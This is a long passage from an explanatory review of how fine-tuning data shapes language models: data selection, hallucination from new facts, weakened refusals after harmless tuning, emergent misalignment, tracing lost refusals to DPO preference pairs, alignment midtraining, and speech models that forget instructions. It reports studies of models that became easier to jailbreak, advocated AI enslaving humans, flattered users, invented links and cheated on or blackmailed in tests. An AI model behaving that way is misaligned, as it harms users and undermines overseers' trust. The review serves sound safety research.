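Small selected sets can beat large ones, but mainly when the large set contains many weak or repetitive examples. The gains are much smaller against carefully built mixtures such as Tülu and SmolTalk. Selection methods also transfer poorly between data pools. Four of the seven methods that Ivison and colleagues examined did worse when choosing from 5.8 million examples than from 200,000. *LASER* (2025) describes earlier results as often brittle, and its own method brought no significant gain when the source data leaned heavily towards two of seven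 task categories.

### Closeness to the model's own writing

A response can be correct and well written but still unlike anything the model would produce. SFT then has to change many token probabilities that have nothing to do with the task. *Shape of Thought* tests this by having a language model paraphrase human-written solutions so that they resemble the output of the model being trained. The reasoning stays the same, but training on the paraphrases gives better results.

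*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) also links more predictable training responses to better tuned models. Three strong models answered the same 1.89 million questions, and the researchers kept only verified answers. The best model was trained on responses from AM-Thinking-v1, which had lower perplexity, and scored 84.3% on the 2024 AIME maths competition. Those responses also varied more in length, so their predictability may not be the reason that model did best.

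If a model already has its own style of reasoning, training it on reasoning in a different style can harm it. *Weasel* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, reports that training on another model's reasoning sometimes left a model worse than before. The study avoided this by keeping the expert's actions but having the model write its own reasoning for them. A similar method, justifying known answers, harmed learning in maths. It may work here because choosing the next click is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing a derivation. Developers of speech models use self-generated targets for a similar reason.

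### Gaps between tuning data and pretraining text

Liang and colleagues looked at closeness in subject matter. Their idea was that a model can't make full use of what it learned in pretraining if the tuning data never touches large parts of it. They converted samples of a model's pretraining text and its tuning examples into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then reduced each list to two coordinates, so that every text became a point on a map. For each pretraining text, they estimated how densely tuning examples covered that part of the map:

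density at a point = average over all tuning examples of K(distance from the point to the example)

Here K is a function that decreases with distance. Text whose density was below a threshold counted as missing from the tuning data. For OLMo 7B, the missing texts included code and scientific literature. Qwen2.5-72B turned them into questions and answers, which were added to the original tuning set.

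The additions raised the average score by 3.8 points for OLMo 7B, 1.1 for MAP-Neo 7B and 0.9 for Pythia 12B. Cutting the enlarged OLMo set back to its original size still left a gain of 2.1 points, so some of the improvement came from the new content rather than the extra volume. Replacing the original set entirely with rewritten text lowered the average by 0.6 points. The best results came from additions smaller than 10% of the original set, probably because the rewritten examples were lower in quality than the originals.

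Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, OLMo improved from 17.7% to 24.8%, which is about what guessing would give. The improvement may come from answering in the expected format. The experiments also lack a control that adds randomly chosen rewritten pages to the original set, so we can't tell whether filling the gaps mattered or whether any rewritten web text would have helped. A two-dimensional map also shows only roughly what a dataset covers.

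### What imitation adds

Much of this data comes from stronger assistants or models that imitate them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined what open models gained from copying such assistants. The open models improved in style and adherence to instructions, but did not catch up in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the responses had trouble seeing this gap.

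The experiments by Ivison and colleagues show the same split. In the earlier table, the model trained on high-IFD examples had the best AlpacaEval score and the worst average. They attribute its AlpacaEval score to the kind of data the method selected, since training on text from GPT models tends to raise scores on that test. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern when trained on examples similar to Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests. Its AlpacaEval score was 84.5, compared with 75.6 for a random sample, but its average was 67.3, compared with 74.6. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would have chosen the model with the lower average both times.

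Imitating full reasoning has proved more useful than imitating finished answers. Yu and colleagues trained models only on maths solutions, then tested them on general knowledge, science and programming. Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 27.4% to 37.3%. Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the base model scored below chance on GPQA. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives clearer evidence because it could already follow instructions. Training it on solutions from Qwen3-4B, a model half its size, raised its average from 25.7% to 32.2% when the solutions were correct and to 31.3% when they were wrong. It improved on all three tests.

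Copying can therefore add measurable skill when the copied text shows how to work through a problem. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned to organise existing knowledge into long, step-by-step arguments. The 2023 finding about facts still largely holds, because a maths solution contains few facts that would help a model answer questions about history or medicine.

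## How does training data shape a model's honesty, safety and character?

Fine-tuning examples affect more than the task they demonstrate. Laubrock's 2,000 labels on news texts, for example, changed how a model judged chat messages, though the training data contained none. A model's honesty, refusals and personality can change in the same way, often without any example that mentions them.

### New facts and forgotten ones

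A tuning dataset usually contains some facts that the base model never learned. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and others reported that training on such facts makes a model hallucinate (state falsehoods as if they were true) more. One explanation is that training on examples with answers it had no way of knowing may teach the model to answer whether it knows or not.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and tested this explanation. They first asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts held out of training.

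In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the left-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell to 78% as the model memorised the unknown facts. A model trained only on known facts ended at 96%, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million realistic names lowered accuracy on the left-out facts by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. This is evidence against the model simply learning to answer regardless of what it knows, since both kinds of name should then do equal harm. It is also evidence against the model running out of room, since the harm should then grow with the number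 of facts, whatever the names.

The paper explains this with a simple model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the scores of the possible answers for Milan:

change in a country's score for Milan = learning rate × effect on that country × similarity of Bergadena and Milan

The similarity is between the model's internal states for the two names. The effect is positive for "Greece", so enough such changes can make the model answer "Greece" instead of "Italy" for Milan. The formula predicts the order of the losses but not their size. When the team tested four kinds of name, with 10,000 facts each, the loss rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities.

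These results count against the first explanation only for facts the model already knew. None of the test questions called for "I don't know", so the experiment can't show whether the tuned model also guesses more. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an analysis which found that when tuned models can't answer a question, they imitate the responses to unknown questions in their tuning data. A model will tend to answer confidently if those responses were confident, and should tend to admit ignorance if they admitted it. Developers therefore have to test what the base model knows before writing examples that admit ignorance, so that they don't teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

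Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = ordinary SFT loss + KL(p_snapshot ‖ p_current)

Here p_snapshot is the probability that an early copy of the model gives each next token, and p_current is the probability that the model in training gives it. The penalty cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention weights also protected old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

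The team also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear only in passing.

| Training on Alpaca | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| SFT with the penalty | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| SFT of attention weights only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary instruction tuning lowered this model's score by only about 2.5 points compared with no training, much less than the deliberately difficult mixture of facts did. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still hold some of the lost facts and merely fail to recall them.

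### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Companies often take a model that already refuses harmful requests and tune it further for a field such as medicine. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tuned three such models in this way on datasets that contained nothing harmful. They then asked each model 5,000 harmful questions and another 5,000 written as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses. It leaves out jailbreaks for Mistral and Qwen2, which had already failed on more than 86% of them before this tuning.

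| Tuning data | Llama-3 | Llama-3, jailbreaks | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Medical answers | 15.3 | 95.8 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
| Medical answers, reformatted | 4.5 | 70.3 | 37.7 | 6.3 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 73.4 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| Python code, reformatted | 2.7 | 36.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Science and maths | 3.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| Science and maths, reformatted | 1.5 | 32.2 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
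| Singapore culture | 4.1 | 29.0 | 21.7 | 4.4 |

After training on code or science, Llama-3 still refused almost all the plain questions, but it became much easier to jailbreak. A developer who tested only plain questions would have missed the change.

The Singapore dataset did little harm to safety and made Llama-3 harder to jailbreak. Its answers were laid out in lists, so Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the other datasets in that layout without changing their meaning. This reduced the loss of safety in most cases. However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a safety-trained assistant, so some of the benefit may have come from its wording rather than the layout.

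The wording of the answers mattered as well as their layout. Thousands of the Singapore answers contained phrases such as "as an AI". After Li and colleagues put the dataset in the medical answers' format and then removed these phrases, Llama-3's rate of unsafe responses to plain questions rose from 3.1% to 39.3%. Adding role-play, which gives the model a different identity, raised it to 64.2%. Llama-3's refusals seem to be tied to its role as an AI assistant, and examples that replace that role weaken the refusals even when the examples are about local food or festivals.

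A more direct remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, which can prevent the loss of safety, according to earlier studies. Automatic quality filters may undermine the indirect remedies. Li and colleagues tested five reward models and found that they often scored the reformatted answers lower than the originals, so a developer who used these models to select data for skill might discard the safer version.

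### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on bad answers to one kind of request can also change how it responds to unrelated requests. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on a paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes the best-known case. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions had security flaws. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile responses to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, the tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

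Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the largest controlled comparison here, with eight open models and 13 datasets. They tested each tuned model on about 3,200 prompts for eight behaviours, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out prompts on the same subject as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

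shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from 20% to 60% would have a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, about 0.2 to 0.3 for five other models, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size made no clear difference. Qwen3.8's small shift may be due to its unusual architecture, because the LoRA weights reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers.

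For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a copy of each model on the same prompts with good responses. These copies hardly changed, so the bad responses caused the changes in the other models. This result seems to conflict with the loss of refusals after harmless medical tuning, but the studies used different data. Domingues and colleagues also trained for a single pass and used no specially designed jailbreaks, so their copies might have lost some resistance that the tests didn't measure.

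The original demonstration was hard to reproduce. On the eight questions that most studies use, models tuned on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on average, although they showed more discrimination on the broader tests. Some of the larger effects are also uncertain. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

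### Why would insecure code affect other answers?

Some researchers think that narrow training strengthens a villainous character that the model learned from stories and other text in pretraining. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites evidence for this from Soligo and colleagues, who found similar directions in the internal states of models tuned on different datasets. They used a direction from one model to suppress misaligned behaviour in another. Others think the model learns the intention behind the data. A programmer who puts security flaws into code without mentioning them is probably malicious, so a model that learns to write such code may learn to act maliciously in general.

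Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue for a less dramatic explanation, which is that the bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before any harmful tuning, they recorded each model's internal states for the training prompts and for 822 real user prompts that had a possible harmful answer. They measured how far each user prompt lay from the average training prompt:

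distance = 1 − cosine similarity

After tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful responses. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the untuned models. Averaging the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time probably made the correlation look stronger than it would be for single prompts. The judge model's ratings also correlated only moderately (0.60) with a person's.

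The format of the examples mattered too. When the team changed the format but kept the content, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned responses fell by about half on average. Most user prompts are closer in form to a request for advice than to a coding task.

Li, Dai and colleagues also found that the shared direction is less general than it had seemed. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, meaning they were unrelated. Using the insecure-code direction to correct the model tuned on medical advice made it more misaligned. When a prompt told an untuned model to be evil, its responses were no more harmful on prompts close to the training data than on other prompts. This is evidence against the idea that tuning activates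 one evil character everywhere.

Distance predicts where harmful responses will appear, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on bad medical advice gives harmful answers about money rather than merely incorrect ones. Something in pretraining must connect bad medical advice to harmful financial advice, and that could still be a character or an inferred intention.

It is also unclear how deep the change goes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Domingues and colleagues cite a different problem. Some remedies only hide the misalignment, so the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when the prompt contains certain cues.

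### Tracing lost refusals to preference pairs

The researchers in these experiments knew which examples were bad because they had added them. Developers choose the hundreds of thousands of examples in an ordinary post-training dataset with good intentions, but some still have unwanted effects. For example, Olmo 3's largest Instruct model scored lower on safety after DPO than before it. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels similarly found that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter version became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

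In September 2026, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) described how the interpretability company Goodfire had traced such a loss to individual examples. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected response in each of Olmo 3's preference pairs, along with the models from before and after DPO.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out Goodfire's method. It runs both responses in each pair through a model that has had SFT but not DPO. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal states down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request. The method then compares how often a feature appears in the two responses. For a group of similar pairs, the signal is

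signal = average of (preferred − rejected) in the group − the same average in all other pairs

If refusal features have a strongly negative signal among pairs about crime fiction, DPO on those pairs should make the model refuse less when a request is framed as a story. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes general differences, such as preferred responses being longer.

Bhalla and colleagues then checked the predictions by running DPO, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model's responses changed for features across the whole dataset, and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt.

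As predicted, the model complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example of the preference pairs responsible. The prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI and find a dealer who sells a certain substance. The preferred response plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

Such pairs may have got in because of how the developers built the dataset. In many pairs, the preferred response is simply the one from a larger Qwen model, and the rejected response is from a smaller one. These pairs would reward compliance wherever only the larger model complied, although nobody had decided that they should. *Olmo 3* describes steps to stop preference data from making responses too long, but the developers already knew about that side effect.

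### Removing, swapping and counteracting examples

An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), measured the effect of changing the data for a similar problem in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, this model refused harmful requests such as one for a message spreading lies about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Goodfire gave every preference pair a score:

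score = cosine similarity of (response after DPO − response before DPO) and (preferred − rejected)

Each response is represented here by the model's average internal state while processing it. The first difference, averaged over 150 harmful requests, represents the unwanted change, so a high score means the pair pushes the model in that direction. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused.

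Goodfire then repeated DPO with altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 reduced harmful responses by 63%, with no loss in maths, instruction following or willingness to answer harmless questions. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top pairs reduced harmful responses by 78% but slightly lowered the maths score. The responses in the dataset came from twenty language models, and removing everything from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%.

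For the newer dataset, Bhalla and colleagues got the most consistent results by leaving the pairs in and changing the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low, and it preserved much of DPO's gain in ability. A larger λ can push a model toward the opposite behaviour, whereas removing examples can only stop it from learning something. Another method adds a prompt during training that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, which is meant to keep the model from learning it as a general habit. This worked for traits the researchers had planted, such as constantly mentioning goblins, but gave no consistent benefit for refusals.

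Other problems were harder to fix. After DPO, the model gave more links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links were invented. It also flattered users who sent it meaningless theories about physics. Changes to the training only partly reduced both problems, and the reduction in flattery was too small to be statistically reliable. The method also found that DPO made the model more willing to write a kind of fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Filtering out questionable fan fiction didn't fully stop the model from learning to write it, perhaps because the SFT data contained a much larger cluster of the same kind.

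### When no particular examples are responsible

Rosser and Lee report in an Alignment Forum post that tracing often fails for the habits a model picks up in SFT. They tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model on about 25,000 examples and looked at seven habits, including using bold text, giving both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For nearly every habit except refusing, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random.

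Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model produce it less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of responses with bold text either. Models trained only on coding problems developed most of the same behaviours.

Rosser and Lee tuned a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned responses 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model ranked highest reduced this rate to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

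Their best guess is that Olmo's mid-training had already taught the base model an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any SFT data brings it out. Removing examples would then do little, because the remaining ones bring out the same character. This explanation fits the finding that models tuned only on poems or arithmetic can answer all sorts of requests. However, the study used small LoRA runs, so full-scale training might give a different result.

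### Giving a model a character on purpose

Developers also choose data to give a model the character they want. They can start with a written description, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which lists rules for how its models should behave. People or models then write responses that follow the description, or use it to pick the better of two responses, and the results become data for SFT or preference training.

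Bhalla and colleagues found that a single trait can be easy to strengthen. They changed the sign in their reward formula so that it rewarded playfulness, and the model became more playful as λ rose, though it lost slight ability at high values of λ. But the same approach did not reduce general flattery below its level after SFT. They think this is because few of the preference pairs differed in flattery, so the model had few examples to learn from.

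Another approach is to shape a model's expectations about AI before it trains on any conversations. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn from them that AI behaves this way. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on invented documents. Models chose harmful actions more often after training on documents about badly behaved AI, and less often after training on documents about well-behaved AI.

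In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether this lasts through the long reasoning training that newer models get. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents from Tice and colleagues' collection, in which an AI faces a temptation and acts well. A second copy got 230,000 documents in which the AI acts badly, and a third got neither. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. OpenAI then trained all three copies with SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and other reasoning problems, leaving out safety training because it could have hidden the differences.

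On multiple-choice questions about situations much like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. The gaps mostly disappeared in seven tests of ordinary chat. The copy trained on good AI did clearly better only in a test of whether it would blackmail someone, and it did worse than the copy trained on bad AI in a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well in every chat test as the copy trained without the documents. The average scores didn't differ significantly in tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating.

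OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make good and bad conduct more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. That would explain why stories about bad AI did no lasting harm, but the study didn't test this explanation. Scores on most of the chat tests also rose during reinforcement learning, although none of that training was about safety.

This looks very different from emergent misalignment, in which a few thousand examples changed a model's behaviour broadly. One likely reason is that the model was trained to write the insecure code itself, while the documents only described what other AI systems did. Timing may also matter, because researchers usually test for emergent misalignment immediately after the harmful tuning, whereas OpenAI's models went through a great deal of other training before they were tested.

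The result applies to one collection of fictional scenarios, and OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few. It suggests trying demonstrations of good conduct, explanations of the Model Spec, or documents introduced earlier, during pretraining. Future tests would also need to check whether such documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested, because it might then score higher without behaving better in real use.

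## How are models trained on spoken tasks, and why do they forget how to follow instructions?

Narrow training can change how a model responds to requests the training never covered. Speech models are especially prone to this because the easiest way to teach a text assistant to process sound is to train it on a few narrow tasks, such as transcription. The assistant may then transcribe or caption every recording, even when the user asks for a story.

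### Encoder, adapter and backbone

Most models that understand speech combine an audio encoder, an adapter and a backbone model, which is usually a text assistant that has already been instruction-tuned. *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) describes this design and its common tasks, which are transcribing, translating, summarising and answering questions about recordings.

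*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Tsinghua University and ByteDance. The model has two encoders, one from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and one for sounds other than speech. Each produces 50 lists of features per second of audio. The adapter takes these in windows of 17, about a third of a second, and condenses each window into one list of the same size as the backbone uses for a text token. It weights each position in the window by comparing it with a trained list of numbers called a query. A 30-second recording becomes 88 condensed lists. The backbone, Vicuna 13B, receives these with a written instruction and generates a text response.

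Training uses the ordinary SFT loss, with the recording as part of the input. Developers differ in which weights they train. Tang and colleagues froze the encoders and Vicuna's own weights, and trained the adapter and a set of LoRA weights, which together make up about 33 million weights, or 0.24% of the model. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, trained only the adapter, which has 131 million of their model's 8.8 billion weights. Xiaomi trained all of MiMo-Audio's weights. Freezing the backbone preserves everything it learned from text, but the rest of the model then has to turn sound into something the backbone can already use.

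### Three kinds of request

When a user speaks an ordinary request, such as the one for a tiramisu recipe, the words contain everything the model needs. Developers can therefore turn a text dataset into speech by having a synthetic voice read it. Most of VoiceBench, a widely used test of voice assistants, consists of text benchmarks converted this way.

A user can also ask how something was said, for example whether the speaker sounds sad. A transcript doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to use prosody or other properties of the voice. Many models use this information poorly even when they represent it, which is the subject of *Represented but Ignored* (2026).

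Finally, a user can ask for speech of a given kind, such as a sad or fast reply. SALMONN and DeSTA2.5-Audio cannot do this because they do not produce speech. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tests such requests in 1,000 conversations per model, combining 10 speaking styles with 100 topics, and checks whether each spoken turn still has the requested style. It requests one style at a time because the models could not keep to even one consistently. In *VCB Bench* (2025), GPT-4o-Audio averaged 82.9 out of 100 on such requests in spoken English, with 90.0 for controlling style and 76.3 for switching language. On the Chinese requests, all the models scored lower in subjective ratings than on automatic measures.

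### Making spoken datasets from text

There are few large collections of spoken requests with good responses, so developers convert other data. Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, wanted to teach reasoning to Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. They started with 1.8 million text examples that included written-out reasoning and converted them in three steps:

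1. They removed every example whose question had more than 60 words, which left about 690,000. Many of the longer ones asked for a summary of a long text, which people rarely read aloud to an assistant.
2. A language model rewrote the questions, reasoning and answers so that they would sound natural in speech.
3. A speech synthesiser read the questions and answers aloud. The reasoning stayed as text, which Moshi can generate silently before it speaks.

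Tuning on this data raised Moshi's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 30.2% to 77.7%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, rose only from 8.7% to 16.1%. Moshi was also trained to transcribe the user's words as it listened, and its ARC-Easy score was 55.8% without this part of the training.

In a smaller experiment, Shih and colleagues tuned Moshi on spoken versions of GSM8K's training problems, and the results depended heavily on what the examples contained. Moshi solved 17.5% of the test problems after training on examples with written reasoning, but only 3.5% after training on questions and answers alone, less than half as many as before tuning. The original Moshi had sometimes reasoned aloud before answering, and training on direct answers stopped it from doing so. Spoken reasoning worked about as well as written reasoning, at 17.2%, but made the whole response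 three times as long.

Other developers start with recordings and add instructions. Ugan, Züfle and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following*, built a dataset of just over a million examples for a competition that included a task that entrants were not told about in advance. They joined short recordings into long ones, had language models write questions and summaries from transcripts, and translated the results into three more languages. For talks from a computational linguistics conference, a model wrote five questions per transcript, including one that the talk did not answer.

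To keep the model from specialising too narrowly, Ugan and colleagues added 380,000 multiple-choice examples and 71,000 general instructions, for which a synthetic voice read the accompanying text. They also changed how often training drew on each kind of task:

share of task i = √nᵢ / (√n₁ + √n₂ + …)

where nᵢ is the number of examples for task i. This raised transcription, which had only 19,000 examples, from 1.8% of the training data to 6.1%.

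Converting text data to speech works best for ordinary requests. A synthetic voice reading a maths problem usually has no particular emotion for a model to detect, so data about how people speak mostly has to come from labelled recordings, which are much scarcer. SALMONN's instruction-tuning data contained about 480,000 examples of transcription and 4,000 of recognising emotion.

### Task over-fitting in SALMONN

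Tang and colleagues first trained SALMONN to transcribe speech and caption other sounds. They then tuned it on 2.3 million examples of 12 tasks, including translation into Chinese, recognising speakers and answering questions about recordings. The model did well on the tasks it was trained on. But when they asked it for a story based on a recording, it never wrote one, and it often responded as if to a common training instruction, such as a request for a caption. Tang and colleagues called this problem "task over-fitting".

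They explained it with Bayes' rule. For a recording X, an instruction I and a response Y,

p(Y | X, I) = p(Y | X) · p(I | Y, X) / p(I | X)

The factor p(Y | X) is how likely the response is given the recording alone. The factor p(I | Y, X) is how well the instruction fits the response. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which is most likely.

Suppose training has made a caption a million times as likely as a story, given only the recording. An instruction to write a story raises the odds of a story over a caption 10,000-fold, but the caption is still 100 times as likely, so the model writes a caption. The preference built up in training is especially strong for transcripts and captions because they leave little room for variation.

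Measurements supported the explanation. The tuned model gave a higher probability per token to the caption than to the story, even when the instruction asked for a story.

### Twelve stories in twelve steps

Since only the adapter and the LoRA weights had changed, Tang and colleagues tried weakening the LoRA weights after training:

weights in use = original weights + s × LoRA update

During training, the scaling factor s was 4. When s was reduced to about 2, the model suddenly began to write stories and answer spoken questions, but it became considerably worse at the tasks it had been trained on.

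They then used the weakened model to repair the full-strength one. The weakened model generated 12 stories about audio clips, and they trained the full-strength model on these for 12 steps, one story per step. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the instruction and the percentage that were correct.

| Task absent from the earlier training | Followed, before | Followed, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
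|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a spoken question | 29 | 98 | 19 | 41 |
| Extracting details from a spoken command | 77 | 99 | 33 | 41 |
| Answering a spoken question about background sounds | 4 | 73 | 2 | 50 |
| Writing a story about a recording | 0 | 100 | – | – |

Audiobook transcription did not get worse, though sound captioning declined somewhat. Tang and colleagues measured only the number of different words in the stories, not their quality.

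Twelve stories can't have taught a model to answer questions, so the repair must have restored access to an ability Vicuna already had. LIMA's 30 dialogues had a similar effect on follow-up questions. The repaired SALMONN followed instructions but often answered incorrectly. It got 41% of the spoken questions right, compared with 77% for Vicuna when it received a Whisper transcript of the questions instead of the sound.

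The choice of examples mattered. Training on long transcripts did not help, presumably because it strengthened the same preference for transcribing. Stories based on written descriptions instead of recordings hardly helped either. Training on questions about recordings, paired with long answers, did work, but the model then repeated itself in 4.6% of its responses, compared with 0.1% after training on stories.

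LoRA is not the only possible cause of the problem. Deng, Sun and Woodland (2024), in *Wav2Prompt*, found that a model trained on transcription had trouble translating on request even though its backbone was completely frozen. They attribute this to the encoder, which only has to learn to produce output that leads the backbone to a correct transcript when the instruction asks for one. Training does not ensure that the same output will work with other instructions.

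Deng and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to produce one list of numbers for each token in the transcript, as close as possible to the list that the backbone uses for that token in text:

loss = transcription loss + γ × squared distance from the text tokens + μ × error in the number of tokens

The constants γ and μ set how much each part counts. Trained only on transcription data, the model could translate and answer questions roughly as well as a system that transcribes first and gives the transcript to the backbone. However, this target contains only the words, so the method doesn't train the encoder to preserve the speaker's tone of voice.

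Task over-fitting can also appear in newer models. Ugan and colleagues had their 2026 model write a label for the requested task before responding. It labelled almost every transcription request as a summary request, and 79% of the words in its transcripts were wrong. Summaries made up only about two percentage points more of the training data than transcripts.

### Measuring what speech training costs

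If a speech model gives a bad answer, it may have misheard the recording or failed to follow the instruction. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) separates these problems by adding constraints that don't depend on the sound. For example, a prompt might ask the model to transcribe a recording entirely in capital letters. The model passes if it uses capitals, even if the transcript is full of errors. Other constraints require an answer in quotation marks, a story of at least 100 words or step-by-step reasoning. A program checks most of the constraints, and GPT-4o judges the reasoning.

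Each speech model's backbone takes the same test with a text description of the recording, containing a transcript and the speaker's apparent gender and emotion. The forgetting rate compares the two scores:

forgetting rate = (speech model's score − backbone's score) / backbone's score

SALMONN followed 36.9% of the constraints and its backbone followed 74.1%, so its forgetting rate is (36.9 − 74.1) / 74.1, or −50.2%. The table gives the results for the speech models with a comparable backbone.

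| Speech model | Backbone | Backbone's score | Speech model's score | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | Vicuna 7B | 64.7 | 29.2 | −54.9% |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B | 74.1 | 36.9 | −50.2% |
| BLSP-emo | Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.3 | 60.2 | −17.9% |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 76.1 | −17.7% |
| DeSTA2 | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 89.2 | −3.6% |

LTU-AS and SALMONN were trained on instructions for particular speech tasks, while the other three were trained on responses generated by their own backbones. The models differ in many other ways, so the table alone can't show that the training data was the reason.

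Qwen2-Audio-Instruct has no forgetting rate because its developers built it on a base model that had never been instruction-tuned. It learned to follow instructions from speech data alone and scored 47.1%. It never produced valid JSON, a common data format, when asked to. Adding a constraint that concerned only the form of the answer also reduced its accuracy in recognising emotion from 67.5% to 39.5%.

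Lu and colleagues also tested SALMONN with weaker LoRA weights.

| Strength of LoRA weights | Constraints followed | Words transcribed wrongly | Emotion recognised | Gender recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36.9% | 2.6% | 33.0% | 72.5% |
| One half | 64.3% | 4.9% | 31.5% | 14.5% |
| One eighth | 68.1% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 1.5% |
| One thirty-second | 65.9% | 13.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |

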